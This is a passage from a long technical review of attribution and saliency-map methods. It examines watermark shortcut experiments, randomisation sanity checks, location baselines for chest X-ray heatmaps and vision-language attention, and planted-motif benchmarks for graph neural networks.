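Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained. The presence or absence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% (Deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε), while the type of training, confounded or balanced, explained 2% or 3%. They conclude that attributions mostly reflect how much something stands out in the picture (its salience) and, to a small extent, what the network learned.

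The 2–3% figure probably makes the methods look worse than they are. It pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the difference between those two groups is far larger than any other effect. On watermarked cats alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that whether training was confounded or balanced explains roughly a tenth of the variation for Integrated Gradients and a fifth for LRP-αβ. So the methods did respond to the shortcut, but a user can see this response, such as a ratio of 1.89 against 1.72, only by comparing the network with a second one trained on balanced data.

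### Inverted colours and altered lightness

The watermark made pixels brighter and added sharp edges, so either could have attracted the attributions. To separate the two effects, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour code inverted, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. An edge filter gives the same result under both codes, apart from its sign.

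The attributions changed a great deal. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark region less importance when the watermark was there than when it wasn't. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the region more importance when the watermark was there, so the two variants of LRP gave opposite results for the same networks.

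Part of the reason is that Integrated Gradients multiplies its averaged gradient by a pixel's distance from the baseline, which is usually zero. Under the normal code zero is black, so the pixels of a bright watermark are far from the baseline and get a large multiplier, whereas under the inverted code zero is white and the same pixels get a small one. A user who wants to know whether the watermark mattered should get the same answer however the file stores brightness. The two results could be defended as answers to different questions, about what happens when pixels go black or go white, but the user asked neither of those questions.

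A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole pictures. In the confounded version, the researchers darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these pictures reached an AUROC of 96.8 on similar data, but only 64.3 when lightness no longer depended on the class, so they had relied on it heavily. The networks received each picture as three channels (hue, lightness and saturation), and the researchers measured how much importance the lightness channel got compared with the average channel.

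If attributions reflected the shortcut the networks had learned, the lightness channel should have received the most importance in the confounded networks, in dark pictures as well as bright ones, because those networks used darkness as a clue to an animal. Four of the five methods instead gave it more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of training. The fifth, Deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in both dark and bright pictures for the confounded networks and showed no noticeable difference for the others, as a user would want. That result is hard to generalize, because in the watermark study Deconvolution hardly distinguished between confounded and balanced training on the cat pictures (1.38 against 1.36).

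### Earlier tests with randomised networks

Researchers suspected before these studies that saliency maps mostly highlight what stands out in the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that destroy what a network has learned and check whether the map changes.

In its weight test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output one layer at a time, and compared the new maps with the original. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from Guided Backpropagation, a relative of Deconvolution that produces crisp, attractive maps, stayed the same however much of the network was random. So did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together.

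The label test used a new network, trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about what a handwritten 0 looks like, and its accuracy on new pictures is no better than chance. Gradients and Grad-CAM changed again, while Guided Backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In the weight test, the outline of a bird stayed recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar too. When they kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Adebayo and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model, f(x) = w · x, where w is the list of weights. The gradient is just w, so a random model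 produces a map of white noise. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each pixel its weight times its brightness:

$$a_i = w_i x_i, \qquad |a_i| = |w_i|\,|x_i|$$

Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.9 and its weight changes from 0.5 to −0.5. Its attribution, brightness times weight, goes from 0.45 to −0.45, but a heatmap of absolute values looks the same. If the weights are random across a whole picture, the heatmap is a noisy copy of the picture, because the bright parts stay bright.

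Edges can also appear because a convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere. All the pixels in an even patch of sky therefore get the same gradient, but at an edge, the filter's response switches on or off from one pixel to the next and the gradient changes with it. Adebayo and colleagues showed this in an untrained network with a single layer, where several methods produced something close to the output of an edge detector.

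Yona and Greenfeld replied that the choice of pictures had biased the tests. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture. A random network may respond to it simply because there is nothing else there, and for a trained network the digit is the right answer. The two maps can then match even if the method is faithful. In Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the remedy is to average over the tasks that a picture could belong to:

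$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big)\, P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

The 2018 tests compared saliency maps from trained and random networks only on the natural task, such as naming the digit. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks in which a trained network should rely on a different part of the picture than a random one. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name whichever belonged to a certain group. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 tests, highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for a random one.

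In the 2026 results, the espresso and the baboon are both conspicuous, so salience alone cannot explain why the map highlighted one rather than the other. When several things stand out, an attribution can show which one the network uses. The evidence for this is thin, though, because it consists of example maps that readers judge by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warned against. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that, once the tasks are fair, the test may be so easy that it cannot distinguish good methods from bad ones.

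*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version of the test that randomises a network from the output backwards. The lower layers keep what they learned until the very end, so a faithful map might well keep some of its original shape. Any change in the map also counts towards passing. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would pass easily, because two maps of noise do not correlate. Passing therefore rules out only one kind of failure, but researchers still infer more from a pass. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity after randomisation to suggest that its highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

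Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) ran a counterpart of the label test for text in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, and both models performed at chance level, as expected. An attribution method with no positional bias would be equally likely to give its top score to a token at any position. They measured how far the positions of the top-scoring tokens departed from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (even) to 1. For sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated Gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16 on the same models.

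Some of this preference may come from the models, which could react more strongly to certain positions even when they have learned nothing useful. But the methods differed widely on the same models, so some of it must come from the methods. The plain gradient had passed the 2018 tests on images, which is a reason not to assume that a method that passes on one kind of data will pass on another. The two removal scores from the previous section, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, did not detect the problem. On a related dataset, both were close to zero for every method, because removing tokens hardly affects a model that is guessing.

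### Features that help without being informative

Suppressors, which help a model only by cancelling noise as the hum sensor did in the previous section, complicate the question of what the balanced networks should highlight. In general form, let s be the signal that the model has to predict and n be unrelated noise:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

Suppose the noise has nine times the variance of the signal. Then 90% of the variance in x₁ is noise, so x₁ alone explains 10% of the variance in s. x₂ alone explains none of it, but together they explain 100%. A well-trained model therefore has to use x₂.

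If s = 1 and n = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 4 to x₁ and −3 to x₂, which sum to the output, as they should. In absolute values, x₂ gets 3 of 7, or 43% of the importance. If the noise is 0.5 instead, x₂ gets 0.5 of 2, or 25%. The importance of x₂ therefore rises with the noise, although x₂ contains no information about s.

A translucent watermark can also act as a suppressor in an image. Pixels where it covers a dog's fur mix fur and watermark. Pixels where it covers plain background show how much brightness the watermark adds, and a network could use them to subtract that brightness from the fur. Clark and colleagues expected that if suppression drove the attributions, the watermark would receive more importance in the balanced networks than in networks trained without watermarks. It received less, so suppression was not the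 main cause here.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, had already tested attribution methods on data with suppressors. Their pictures are 64 by 64 pixels and contain shapes made of four blocks, like Tetris pieces, on a noisy background. A network has to tell a T shape from an L shape. In the simplest task, each shape has a fixed position and the picture is a weighted sum of shape and background. In others, the shape multiplies the background, or moves and rotates. In the task that is hardest to attribute to single pixels, every picture contains both shapes and the label depends on whether their signs match, so neither shape alone gives the answer.

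The background creates the suppressors. With white noise, each pixel is independent of its neighbours, so pixels outside the shape are useless. When the researchers blur the noise, neighbouring pixels become correlated, and a pixel just outside the shape gives information about the noise under the shape. A third version uses photographs as the background. In all three versions, the reference answer is the set of pixels in the shapes, so any credit for a background pixel counts as an error.

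The main score is precision, the share of the k pixels with the highest attribution that lie inside the shapes, where k is the number of pixels the shapes cover. A second score measures how far, in pixels, the attribution would have to move to match the reference. Neither score penalises a method much for leaving out part of a shape, because the network may not need all of it.

The benchmark tests sixteen attribution methods on three types of network and compares their maps with four that ignore the network: two edge filters, random numbers and the picture itself. Popular methods often failed to beat the edge filters and the random maps by a significant margin. They also gave very different explanations for different types of network trained on the same task.

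Doing worse than random numbers is a bad result under any definition. But the scoring follows the statistical association property, so on the blurred backgrounds it would penalize a method for correctly reporting that a network uses a suppressor. The white-noise backgrounds contain no suppressors, so they are a fairer test for anyone who thinks an attribution should report whatever changes the output.

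### Could it be right to highlight a useless watermark?

The same disagreement applies to the 2026 watermark study. A watermark can change a network's output even if it carries no information about cats and dogs, and a map that highlights such a watermark may be faithful.

The AUROC table supports this objection. Networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8 on clean pictures, 87.1 when half the pictures of each animal had a watermark and 84.7 on the confounded pictures. The watermark must have changed their outputs, or the scores would have stayed the same. The larger drop on the confounded pictures, where most of the watermarks are on dogs, would make sense if the watermark pushed these networks towards "cat". The importance ratios also fit this reading, because they were highest for the networks trained without watermarks and lowest for the balanced networks, which had learned to handle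 the watermark. On this account, the ratio of 2.44 for Integrated Gradients correctly reflects the effect of an unfamiliar object on the network's output.

The balanced networks are harder to explain in this way. Their AUROC was 88.6 with watermarks on half the pictures and 89.2 with none, so the watermark made almost no difference to their performance. Integrated Gradients still gave the watermark an importance ratio of 1.72, slightly below the 1.79 that an edge filter produces without any network. These networks may have subtracted the watermark, in which case crediting it would be right under the output definition. AUROC cannot show whether they did, because it only measures how well a network ranks many pictures. A direct test would measure how much the watermark changes the network's output between the two copies of each picture, then check whether the importance ratio is higher where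 the output changes more. The study has these copies but uses them to compare attributions.

Clark and colleagues can count the high ratios for balanced and watermark-free training as errors only if the association property defines a correct attribution. To defend those ratios, their critics need the output definition and evidence that the output changed. The output definition seems to describe faithfulness better, since it concerns the network itself. By that definition, the study does not prove that the maps are wrong about the networks trained without watermarks. But people mostly cite the horse pictures to claim that a highlighted watermark reveals a learned shortcut. The 2026 evidence contradicts that claim under either definition, because watermarks were brightest in the maps for networks without the shortcut.

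The inverted-colour result does not depend on this dispute. The confounded networks were about equally accurate under both colour codes (92.3 and 92.2) and lost similar amounts of accuracy when the watermark stopped being a clue, so they presumably used it to a similar extent. Three of the five methods nevertheless gave opposite results for the watermark under the two codes.

The most important limit on the study's conclusion is its use of absolute values. In the 2018 tests, the sign of Integrated Gradients responded to the network's weights when the absolute values hardly did. A confounded network should consistently treat the watermark as evidence for "dog", while a balanced one should not consistently favour either animal. Signed attributions might show this difference, but the importance ratio discards the sign. The result therefore applies fully to heatmaps that show only how important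 each pixel is, and less certainly to those that use different colours for evidence for and against.

The results also depend on the choice of methods. The five tested did not include plain gradients or Grad-CAM, which had passed the 2018 tests. All five ran on their default settings because, Clark and colleagues argue, tuning a method to find the right features requires knowing those features in advance. Default settings fairly reflect how people use these tools, though better settings might have improved the results. The networks were small, with three convolutional layers and pictures of 128 by 128 pixels in the watermark study, and larger networks may behave differently. The researchers also did not control the cats and dogs in the pictures, which may sometimes have received more importance than the watermark.

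A developer who sees a bright watermark in a heatmap can still easily cut the watermark out of some pictures and paste it into others, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did. A tumour or brain lesion also tends to stand out from the tissue around it, but a doctor cannot easily produce the same scan without it.

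## Does overlap with expert markings measure more than where findings usually lie?

Researchers can use an expert's outline to check a heatmap against the disease without altering the scan. However, enlarged hearts all lie in roughly the same place, and fluid around the lungs collects at the bottom of the chest when the patient is upright. A heatmap that always highlighted the place where a finding usually lies would match many outlines without depending on the scan or the model. This location artefact is larger for findings that cover much of the image or vary little in position between patients.

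### What a fixed point would score

The pointing game checks only whether a map's highest point falls inside the marked region, so if the region covers 40% of the image, a random point scores a hit 40% of the time. A well-placed fixed point does better. Let π(u) be the share of patients with the finding whose marked region includes the point u. A method that points at u in every scan has a hit rate of exactly π(u), so the two baselines are

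$$B_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} \pi(u) \qquad\qquad B_{\text{fixed}} = \max_u\, \pi(u)$$

where N is the number of points in the image. The first is the average of π, which equals the average share of the image that the finding covers. The second is the highest value of π, which cannot be below the average. To keep the comparison fair, a researcher should choose the point on one group of patients and test it on another.

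A hit rate H can then be adjusted for a baseline B in the same way that Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

$$\text{Adjusted score} = \frac{H - B}{1 - B}$$

A score of 0 means no better than the baseline, and 1 means perfect. The following numbers are invented:

| | Large finding (40% of the image) | Small finding (4% of the image) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of the attribution method | 0.85 | 0.30 |
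| Hit rate of a random point | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Adjusted for the random point | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Hit rate of the best fixed point | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Adjusted for the fixed point | −0.50 | 0.20 |

The method outperforms a dot fixed in one position only on the small finding. It misses that finding 70% of the time, but its improvement over the dot is a fifth of what a perfect score would achieve. On the large finding, it does worse than the dot, even though its own score is much higher there than on the small finding, including after adjustment for a random point.

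IoU, the overlap score for whole regions, has the same weakness. A method that highlighted the entire image would get an IoU of 0.40 on the large finding and 0.04 on the small one. *Region Proposals for Saliency Map Refinement for Weakly-supervised Disease Localisation and Classification* (2020) reports that a broad saliency map did well on enlarged hearts, the largest finding in the dataset, while a tighter map did better on the rest. An average over findings therefore depends partly on how many large ones the test includes.

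Another adjustment, used in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), divides the share of the attribution inside a region by the share of the image that the region covers. This ratio, called enrichment, is 1 when the attribution is spread evenly. If 60% of the attribution falls on a region covering 40% of the image, the enrichment is 1.5. If 12% falls on a region covering 4%, it is 3. The highest possible values for these two regions are 2.5 and 25, so the ratio tends to favour small regions. It also doesn't account for a region's usual position, so a fixed map centred on the heart would have high enrichment there in almost every patient.

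### Objects in the middle of the photograph

Computer-vision researchers met this problem in weakly supervised localisation. They train a network only on labels, such as "duck", and then use its saliency map to find the duck in the photograph, so nobody has to draw a box around every duck in the training set. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) compared such methods with a baseline that ignores the photograph and always places a round blob in the middle. This baseline is hard to beat because photographers tend to put their subject there. On the difficult photographs in Zhang and colleagues' pointing game, the best method has an adjusted score of 0.52 when the centre point is the baseline.

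Choe and colleagues also objected to how researchers tuned their methods. Turning a heatmap into a box requires a cut-off for what counts as highlighted. Researchers had used box annotations to choose such settings and to decide which version of a network to report, although the task in principle allows only labels. When they gave every method the same small annotated set to tune on, separate from the test images, Choe and colleagues found no major improvement in the five newer methods over class activation mapping, a 2016 predecessor of Grad-CAM. Training a localiser directly on that small set worked better than any of them.

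The same fault can affect a test of explanations. If a researcher widens or smooths a heatmap until it overlaps most with the experts' outlines, the heatmap now contains information about how large those outlines usually are, and that information did not come from the model.

Baselines that use only position are still hard to beat. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) asked vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, to draw boxes on 418 cases from SLAKE, a collection of medical images with questions. A box fixed in the centre had an average IoU of 0.10. Two medical models, Lingshu-7B and MedGemma-4B, had 0.07 and 0.05, and a general-purpose object detector had 0.08. None of the four frontier models was meaningfully better than the centre box. The models drew these boxes on request, so the boxes test whether a model can locate a finding but are weak evidence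 of how it reached a diagnosis. Training one model on expert boxes raised its IoU to 0.39. Some of that gain may come from learning where findings usually lie, and comparing the model with a fixed map fitted to the same training boxes would show how much.

### Heatmaps against radiologists

Medical researchers have mostly compared heatmaps with people. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven saliency methods on ten conditions. All seven did worse than radiologists, and the gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the work, concluded in Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time* that saliency maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

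Comparing heatmaps with radiologists solves only part of the location problem. Large findings are easier for both to locate, so a heatmap that does worse than radiologists on the same findings has a real weakness. But nearly matching them on a large finding in a fixed position is weak evidence that the heatmap depends on the scan, because a dot placed at the same point on every scan might also come close.

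Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison across hospitals. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. These are the pointing-game hit rates of their Grad-CAM maps:

| Network | NIH (191 findings) | Stanford (827 findings) | Hanoi (1,243 findings) |
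|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.487 | 0.541 | 0.327 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.188 | 0.368 | 0.224 |

Radiologists had also marked a point for 520 of the Stanford findings, and the point fell inside the reference outline for 88.8% of them. On the same findings, the rate was 57.5% for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer.

The lower rates in Hanoi do not necessarily mean that the heatmaps were worse there, because the hospitals differ in their mix of findings and in how the findings were marked. The Stanford references are outlines, while the others are boxes, which usually include some surrounding tissue. For DenseNet-121, the hit rate was 0.964 for enlarged hearts at NIH and 0.053 for pleural thickening in Hanoi. Pleural thickening is often a narrow strip at the edge of the lung, which a random point would rarely hit. An enlarged heart is large and always near the middle of the lower chest,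 so the 0.964 may be the least informative hit rate in the study.

Some evidence suggests that the DenseNet-121 maps reflected more than position. Randomising the network's final-layer weights produced maps almost uncorrelated with the originals (0.030), whereas a fixed map would have stayed the same. At Stanford, the hit rate also rose from 0.541 on all marked findings to 0.687 on those the network had detected. Detection in itself would not improve the hit rate of a map that ignored the scan, but the rate could also have risen because the detected findings were larger or more typically placed. The transformer's hit rate fell from 0.368 on all marked findings to 0.151 on detected ones. Its Grad-CAM maps also agreed poorly with LIME and SHAP, which agreed fairly well with each other, so Chapagai and colleagues consider Grad-CAM a weak explainer for that network.

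The influence of usual position is clearer in *Beyond Diagnosis*, which asked general-purpose models for the coordinates of nine findings. GPT-4 did well on findings with a fixed location but struggled with those that can appear anywhere. Its average accuracy was 39.1%, compared with 49.7% for GPT-5, 59.9% for a convolutional network built for the task and 80.1% for radiologists. GPT-5's wrong answers were mostly in anatomically plausible places. Both models are now old, but the pattern is what one would expect from a system that is better at anatomy than at reading the scan.

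### Typical and atypical scans

An audit from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad tested the attention maps of four vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5). The researchers scored the maps against radiologists' markings, and did the same for simple anatomical templates, built from averaged data, that show where findings usually lie. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps"), reports that the attention maps were no more accurate than the templates on typical cases. On atypical cases, where the finding was far from its average position, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma did show localisation that depended on the image.

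A tie on typical cases does not show that the maps were only reproducing a template. When a finding is in its usual place, a template and a faithful map of a model that uses the finding will highlight the same area, as the two methods did on the 60 lesion scans in the earlier example. Suppose a template scores 0.80 on typical cases and 0.10 on atypical ones, while a map that follows the image scores 0.75 and 0.50. If 90% of the cases are typical, the template averages 0.73 and the map 0.725. If half are typical, the template averages 0.45 and the map 0.625. Most collections of scans contain mainly typical cases by definition, so an average over all of them is weak evidence of whether a heatmap follows the image.

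The Hyderabad result is therefore more encouraging for MAIRA-2 and MedGemma than the headline about typical cases suggests. But the press accounts give no scores, so the size of the advantage on atypical cases is hard to judge.

The New Indian Express reports that removing diagnostic information made localisation worse. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggests that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. A model that has diagnosed "fluid around the lung" could then highlight the bottom of the chest without detecting any fluid there.

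Some networks are designed to use the usual locations of findings. *ThoraX-PriorNet* (2022) describes a chest X-ray classifier that receives a map of where each disease tends to occur and uses it to weight regions of the image. A faithful explanation of this network might well resemble that map. When a heatmap matches expert markings no better than a template of usual locations, the explanation method may not reflect the model, or the model may be relying on those locations.

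### True boxes against shifted boxes

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, compared the same heatmap with different boxes, using 637 scans from PadChest, a public collection with radiologists' boxes. They extracted MedGemma's attention from the last word of the question to each of 256 image patches, kept the top tenth of patches, and measured their coverage of the true box, a shifted box, a random box far away and a random box of a different size. If attention follows the disease, the true box should have the highest coverage.

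| Box | Attention coverage |
|---|---|
| True | 0.037 |
| Shifted | 0.042 |
| Random, different size | 0.048 |
| Random, far away | 0.052 |

The true box scored lowest, though the difference from the shifted box is small given the true box's 95% interval of 0.031 to 0.044. Still, there was no sign that attention favoured the disease. The pattern was the same in two fine-tuned versions of MedGemma and across layers of the network.

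The team also used CheXlocalize, a set of Stanford scans on which radiologists had outlined findings pixel by pixel. To check the test itself, they ran it on two classifiers trained on chest X-rays. The classifiers' Grad-CAM maps beat shuffled controls on every measure. Sadanandan and Behzadan take this as evidence that the test can detect good localisation and that the failure came from the vision-language models' heatmaps.

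The contrast is weaker than this conclusion suggests. One classifier put 20.9% of its attribution inside the outlines, and a fine-tuned MedGemma put 21.4% of its attention there. In the pointing game, one set of MedGemma maps beat its shuffled control by 17.1 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points for one of the classifiers. After correction for multiple tests, the maps from one fine-tuned version were significantly better than shuffled ones on at least one measure for eight of the ten findings. The PadChest result shows no link between attention and the marked disease, but on CheXlocalize some of the same models' maps contain information about the disease's location.

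What a shuffled control rules out also depends on what the researcher shuffles. Scrambling the pixels of a heatmap deals with the size of the region, but a template of usual positions would still beat it easily. Swapping the heatmaps of two patients with the same finding is stricter, because the swapped map keeps the usual position and loses only what is specific to the patient. In symbols, if A is the map and G the marked region for patients i and j with the same finding, the quantity of interest is

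$$\text{overlap}(A_i, G_i) - \text{overlap}(A_j, G_i)$$

averaged over many pairs. A fixed template scores exactly zero on this measure, however well it does on ordinary overlap.

### When the model uses something else

An explanation with low overlap can also be correct, as with the leaf in the butterfly picture. Choe and colleagues give the example of ducks, which people often photograph on water. If water is better evidence for the label "duck" than the duck's feet, a method that ranks pixels by this evidence will rank the water pixels higher than the feet. Any cut-off that includes the feet will then also include the water.

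To find out whether this happens in chest X-rays, researchers have to hide the marked region and see whether the answer changes. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did so on 452 scans, in all of which the finding was present. They blacked out the radiologist's box, and for comparison they blacked out an equal area elsewhere, either in the corner farthest from the box or at a matched position in the chest, usually its mirror image on the other side. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed, for the four systems whose answers depended on the image:

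| System | Marked box hidden | Matched position hidden | Far corner hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

Hiding the marked region changed more answers than hiding either a corner of the scan or the matching region on the other side of the chest, so all four systems made some use of the marked region. But even for the most sensitive system, two thirds of the correct answers stayed correct when it was hidden. A faithful heatmap for those scans might reasonably overlap little with the marked region. The corner is too easy a control because it often contains no lung, which makes the systems look more dependent on the disease than they are. For Qwen3-VL-32B, hiding the marked region changed only slightly more answers than hiding the matching region.

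An answer can also legitimately stay the same after a box is hidden. Some findings had several boxes and the researchers hid only one, although results were similar on scans with a single box. A black rectangle over an enlarged heart is roughly as wide as the heart, so a system might still infer the heart's size. Hiding the box for an enlarged heart changed only 1.0% of the RAD-DINO classifier's correct answers, compared with 48.0% of Gemma-4-26B's. Some questions could be answered correctly without the scan. A text-only model given only the question scored 91.8% on these scans, because it nearly always answered yes and every finding was present.

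Sadanandan and Behzadan offer a way to tell how much of a low overlap with a radiologist's markings comes from the attention map and how much from the model. They greyed out the 256 patches of each scan one at a time and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell, which gave a second heatmap based on cause and effect. For the base version of MedGemma, the radiologist's box contained 14.8% of this effect but only 8.7% of the attention. The attention map therefore understated the model's use of the marked region, which accounts for part of the low overlap. But about 85% of the effect lay outside the box, either because the model relied on the wrong regions or because the scan contained evidence that the radiologist did not mark.

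Qwen3-VL-8B had the opposite problem, with 19.8% of its attention inside the box but only 3.1% of the effect of hiding patches. An overlap score would rank its attention maps well above MedGemma's, although hiding patches suggests that it used the marked region much less. The comparison is rough because the patches were larger for Qwen3-VL-8B and because grey patches are unfamiliar input for a model. Even so, a difference this large makes it risky to treat overlap as a measure of what a model used.

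A single model's reliance on the marked region can vary between datasets. On PadChest, removing the marked box had no clearly greater effect on CheXagent, a vision-language model specialised in chest X-rays, than removing a random box of the same size (the interval for the difference included zero). On the Hanoi scans, removing the marked box had a much greater effect than removing a random one. Low overlap between the explanation map and the marked box might therefore accurately reflect the model's behaviour on PadChest, but on the Hanoi scans it would more likely indicate a fault in the map.

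### Is overlap the wrong yardstick?

Defenders of attention maps can reply that they were never meant to outline disease, and that a model may need the rest of the chest to judge one part of it. Radiologists also look beyond the abnormality. In the Hyderabad audit, MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped most with the expert markings, but the two radiologists who rated the heatmaps preferred MedGemma's. The researchers told The New Indian Express that a broader map may be more useful in the clinic because the reader needs to see how far the disease extends.

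This is a fair objection to ranking clinical tools by overlap, but it does not show that the maps are valid explanations, because a radiologist's preference is evidence only that a map is plausible.

In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 attention maps from a system that sorts chest X-rays by urgency and found 54.3% clinically acceptable, although the system's urgency ratings on 100 scans agreed with a radiologist's only slightly better than chance (weighted kappa 0.14). The experts gave 26.7% of the maps the lowest grade, mostly because they highlighted pacemaker leads and other devices, which stand out in an X-ray much as a watermark does in a photograph. Maps for fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs got the best grades. The paper attributes this to the findings' distinct shapes, but size and position would also help, because fluid in the lungs often spreads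 over both lungs and fluid around them usually collects in the same place.

The evidence that overlap measures more than usual location is stronger when researchers compare whole models. *XBench* (2025) found that vision-language models that were better overall at recognizing findings on chest X-rays also produced maps that matched the experts' markings better. It also found that models pretrained on chest X-rays matched the markings better than those trained on general data. So overlap seems to partly reflect how well a model reads scans, even if location priors inflate the individual scores.

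A hospital, however, needs to know whether a particular diagnosis is wrong. Overlap cannot help much here, because a scan without the disease has no outline to compare the heatmap with. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, between 47% and 66% of the findings that the two networks flagged were false alarms, and the pointing game leaves all of these out. *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit for such cases, in which the heatmaps of false positives are reviewed against null controls before a hospital adopts a classifier.

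Chapagai and colleagues could include false alarms by measuring enrichment over the whole chest, which needs no expert marking of the disease. For DenseNet-121, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false alarms, so the maps for wrong answers were just as concentrated on the chest. At NIH, a correct alarm had higher enrichment than a false one 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while the network's confidence was higher for the correct alarm 65% of the time. Keeping only the half of DenseNet-121's NIH alarms with maps most concentrated on the chest would have raised the share of false alarms from 63.6% to 64.8%. In Hanoi, enrichment did better, at 62%, but still fell short of confidence. The chest is a coarse region, and a finer measure might catch more errors.

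## Does a planted feature give the true explanation?

When a heatmap misses a radiologist's outline, either the heatmap or the model may be at fault, and the outline cannot settle which. Researchers plant features to remove this doubt. They add something to the data that determines the label, such as a watermark on every scan with a disease, and train a model on the result. The reasoning behind such a test has four steps:

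1. The label depends on the planted feature.
2. The model predicts the label accurately, so it uses the planted feature.
3. A faithful explanation of the model therefore highlights the planted feature.
4. A method that highlights the planted feature is faithful, and a method that doesn't is unfaithful.

The researcher directly controls only whether the feature is planted, not how the model uses it. An accurate model may predict the label from other features, use only part of the planted one, or respond to its absence. An explanation method may also highlight the feature just because it is conspicuous, as happened in the watermark experiments with networks that had learned no shortcut.

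### Houses and rings

Graph neural networks classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In popular tests of explanations for these networks, researchers attach a small pattern, called a motif, to a random graph and label the graph by its motif. In the BA2Motif dataset, the motif is either a house (a square with a triangular roof) or a ring of five nodes. The motif's nodes serve as the reference answer.

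Faber and colleagues criticised this practice in 2021, in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. One problem, according to the summary of their case in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), is the bias term, a constant that a network adds whatever the input. A network can answer "ring" by default and switch to "house" only when it finds a house. No part of the ring then produced the answer "ring", so an explanation method can be faithful without highlighting it. *DT+GNN* (2022), which builds graph networks out of readable decision trees, describes such a network, which learned to recognise houses and treated rings as "not houses". Its explanations matched the reference for houses but not for rings.

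Redundant evidence causes a different error. If a network recognises a house by the three nodes of its roof, a faithful explanation highlights only those three of the five nodes and finds 60% of the reference. A method that highlights the whole house finds 100%, although the network didn't use two of those nodes. In another example from *DT+GNN*, the task was to recognise nodes that belong to a ring attached to a tree. The network checked whether a node's neighbours had two connections each, so the evidence was the neighbours' own neighbours. In a ring of six, these are two other nodes, but the reference is the whole ring.

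Faber and colleagues also warned that a trivial method might match the reference without using the network. *Distill n' Explain* (2023) tested this with an "explainer" computed only from the adjacency matrix, the table of which nodes are connected. On popular benchmarks, it would have ranked first among the methods for explaining one standard type of graph network. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that on some benchmarks a random choice of nodes or edges can recover the reference.

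Finally, the network may have learned the task badly, or its architecture may force it to process parts of the graph outside the motif. Faber and colleagues proposed three replacement datasets (infection, community and saturation) to avoid all these problems, but these may not be hard either. *Distill n' Explain* reached 94.0% and 99.5% on two of them by explaining a simple stand-in for the network. These scores are less worrying than the success of the adjacency matrix, because the stand-in copies the network.

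### Two rules that fit the same labels

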